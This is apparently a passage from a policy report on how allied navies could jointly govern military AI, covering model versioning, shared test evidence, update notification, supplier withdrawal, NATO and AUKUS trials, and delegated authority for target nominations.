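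Sofia and colleagues also warn that some combinations of versions may be incompatible or lack valid test evidence. If each of the three nations has three versions in use, there are 27 combinations, and the group may have tested only two or three. The group should sail with one tested set, keep an older tested set as a fallback, and treat every other combination as unapproved. Each nation could publish a digital fingerprint of its model so that partners could detect a change without seeing the model.

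According to the white paper, only a programme owner with authority over the whole software stack can do this tracking at scale. A coalition has no such owner. The nearest substitute is a small office that keeps the ledger and can declare a combination unapproved. Each nation would still control its own software. The white paper puts the full scheme in 2029–2030. It rates related tools for finding compatible versions as proven in civilian use but not yet on military systems. A navy should therefore start with a short manual list.

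Accepting allies' test results would save months of repeated testing, but some results transfer better than others. A camera's resolution is the same whoever measures it, but each nation should measure how often its own crews catch errors. Boardman and McNeish call for a new assessment when a force combines individual systems into a larger one. Separate national certificates wouldn't show how the systems behave together.

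Nation A may also be reluctant to share the conditions in which its software fails, since an enemy could exploit them. But Nation B's supervisors can't learn to catch errors that nobody has told them about. Nation A could describe each failure by situation, such as small boats with the sun behind them, and leave out the exact settings that trigger it.

**Notice of updates.** According to The Cove, it is unsettled whether an AI system that only supports decisions needs a new legal review when its model changes. It recommends that Australia publish a trigger for such a review. Coalition partners should notify each other of updates so that allies can review them, stating what has changed and which tests the supplier ran. Until the partners have accepted the new version, its nominations should carry a warning and not be used to support a strike.

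**Withdrawal.** A government can stop using a system its allies depend on after a dispute with the supplier, like the Pentagon's with Anthropic. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) proposes testing any military AI by asking whether the mission can continue if one supplier changes its policy, withdraws its service or fails certification. A coalition should ask the same about each ally. If the group can't protect the convoy without Nation B's vessels, Nation B has little practical freedom to withdraw, and the commodore will be tempted to press Nation B's government to drop its caveats.

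The same paper suggests that allies may do better to standardise the policy layer than the AI model. They would agree on how to record a recommendation's origin, constraints and human authorisation, and how to keep the audit log. Each nation could then use its own supplier's model behind that shared interface. This would make models easier to replace and would suit nations with different laws. But two models may label the same boat differently, so the nations would still need a rule for handling conflicting outputs.

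### What alliances have built

NATO has made the most progress in connecting networks. In Afghanistan, forces from more than three dozen countries at first used separate national networks that mostly couldn't communicate. NATO planners drafted agreements on sharing intelligence and built the Afghan Mission Network, a common way for the force to exchange battlefield information. Lin-Greenberg treats the network as evidence that technical and policy changes can succeed together. NATO then used it as the foundation for Federated Mission Networking, a set of common specifications that lets nations connect their own networks for an operation. NATO approved the implementation plan in 2015.

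NATO's defence ministers set up a Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board in October 2022 to help put the alliance's principles for responsible AI into practice. At its first meeting, in February 2023, the board began work on a certification standard, which it aimed to finish by the end of that year. There is little public evidence that anyone has since used such a standard to certify a weapon. Even a good certificate of responsible development would not replace test results for a particular version, crew and strait. NATO Allied Command Transformation also runs a Data Exploitation Programme that promotes responsible data sharing and common data standards, which the releasable-data clause would need. CSIS's *Calibrating NATO's Vision of AI-Enabled Decision Support* forecasts that NATO will become the global test case for military AI and set the standards for interoperability and responsible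 use, but the results published so far concern data more than weapons.

AUKUS, the security partnership of Australia, Britain and the United States, has gone beyond sharing data. In April 2023, at Upavon in southern England, the three countries used a mixed group of AI-enabled drones and ground vehicles to detect and track military targets. They exchanged AI models and retrained models in flight. Under the task group's rules, however, a model retrained in flight would be a new version that no supervisor had qualified on.

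Other trials have tested joint decision-making. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) describes DASH 3, one of the US Air Force's 2025 series of experiments, in which Canadian and British partners took part. In an account from Nellis Air Force Base, an operator called some of the AI's outputs "about 80% solutions" and said they increased his trust in the system. His trust was reasonable if he used the outputs as drafts and corrected them, but one remark can't show how often crews did so. The Royal Australian Air Force reports that AI cut battle planning from minutes to seconds in a coalition trial while people stayed in charge.

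During the Talisman Sabre exercise in 2025, operators at a control centre in Australia steered Excalibur, an experimental British submarine with no crew, in British waters. The trial shows that operators can steer a vessel from halfway round the world. A trial of allied control would need sailors from one navy to command another navy's vessel, within limits that both governments have agreed.

| Effort | What passed between nations or sites | What it demonstrates |
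|---|---|---|
| Afghan Mission Network, then Federated Mission Networking | Messages and battlefield information | Data exchange |
| NATO's Task Force X Baltic, June 2025 | Positions and contacts from uncrewed vessels | Data exchange |
| AUKUS trial at Upavon, April 2023 | AI models | Exchange of models |
| DASH 3, 2025 | Plans and decisions in a simulation | Joint use of decision aids |
| Excalibur, 2025 | Steering commands from Australia to British waters | Remote control of an unarmed vessel |

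None of these trials put an armed vessel under another nation's command. A useful next trial would disable the gun on one of Nation B's vessels, hand the vessel to the frigate, have the commodore order something a caveat forbids, and check that the vessel does not carry out the order.

### How AI affects decisions among allies

Allied governments also have to decide together whether to use force, and AI may leave them less time to do so. Lin-Greenberg compares this with NATO's problem in the 1970s. Analysts had estimated that the Warsaw Pact would need 30 days to prepare an attack, which gave NATO's leaders a week to choose a response. After the Pact modernised its forces, the estimates fell to 14 days for preparing an attack and four days for choosing a response. NATO gave its senior commanders more authority to order defensive measures without waiting for politicians, improved its communications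 and held more exercises. It later considered giving similar advance authority for missile defence, because missiles arrive too quickly for political consultation.

The caveat matrix is also a form of advance authority, because governments settle beforehand what the commodore may do. Lin-Greenberg acknowledges that junior commanders who are given authority may use force in ways their governments didn't want, and that delegation gives an enemy more people to deceive. The authority should therefore expire, as the frigate's automatic mode does after 40 minutes, and governments should grant it more readily against missiles than against crewed boats.

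His article makes a theoretical argument and ends with questions for later research, such as whether officials trust information from AI less than information from other sources, and whether this differs between countries. Later evidence answers these questions only in part. *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* notes that earlier experiments on such weapons relied almost entirely on American respondents and often described terrorist targets, which may have raised approval. These results are a poor guide to what Nation B's parliament would accept against fishing boats that might be armed.

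Wargames have mostly tested AI in other roles. In the National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026), defence attachés from NATO countries played an Arctic defence game against an AI that represented Russia. The attachés and outside specialists on Russia then judged how plausible its behaviour was. Such a game could help allies practise deciding quickly together, but it doesn't show whether they would believe a warning from each other's AI.

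A fairly cheap experiment could test whether officers judge target nominations from an ally's AI differently from those of their own country's AI. Researchers could show officers from several countries the same nominations, some of them wrong, and randomly label each as coming from their own country's AI or an ally's. If officers rejected more correct nominations when the label named an ally, joint training would be sensible. If they accepted more wrong ones, the console should hide which country's AI made the nomination until the supervisor has classified the target.
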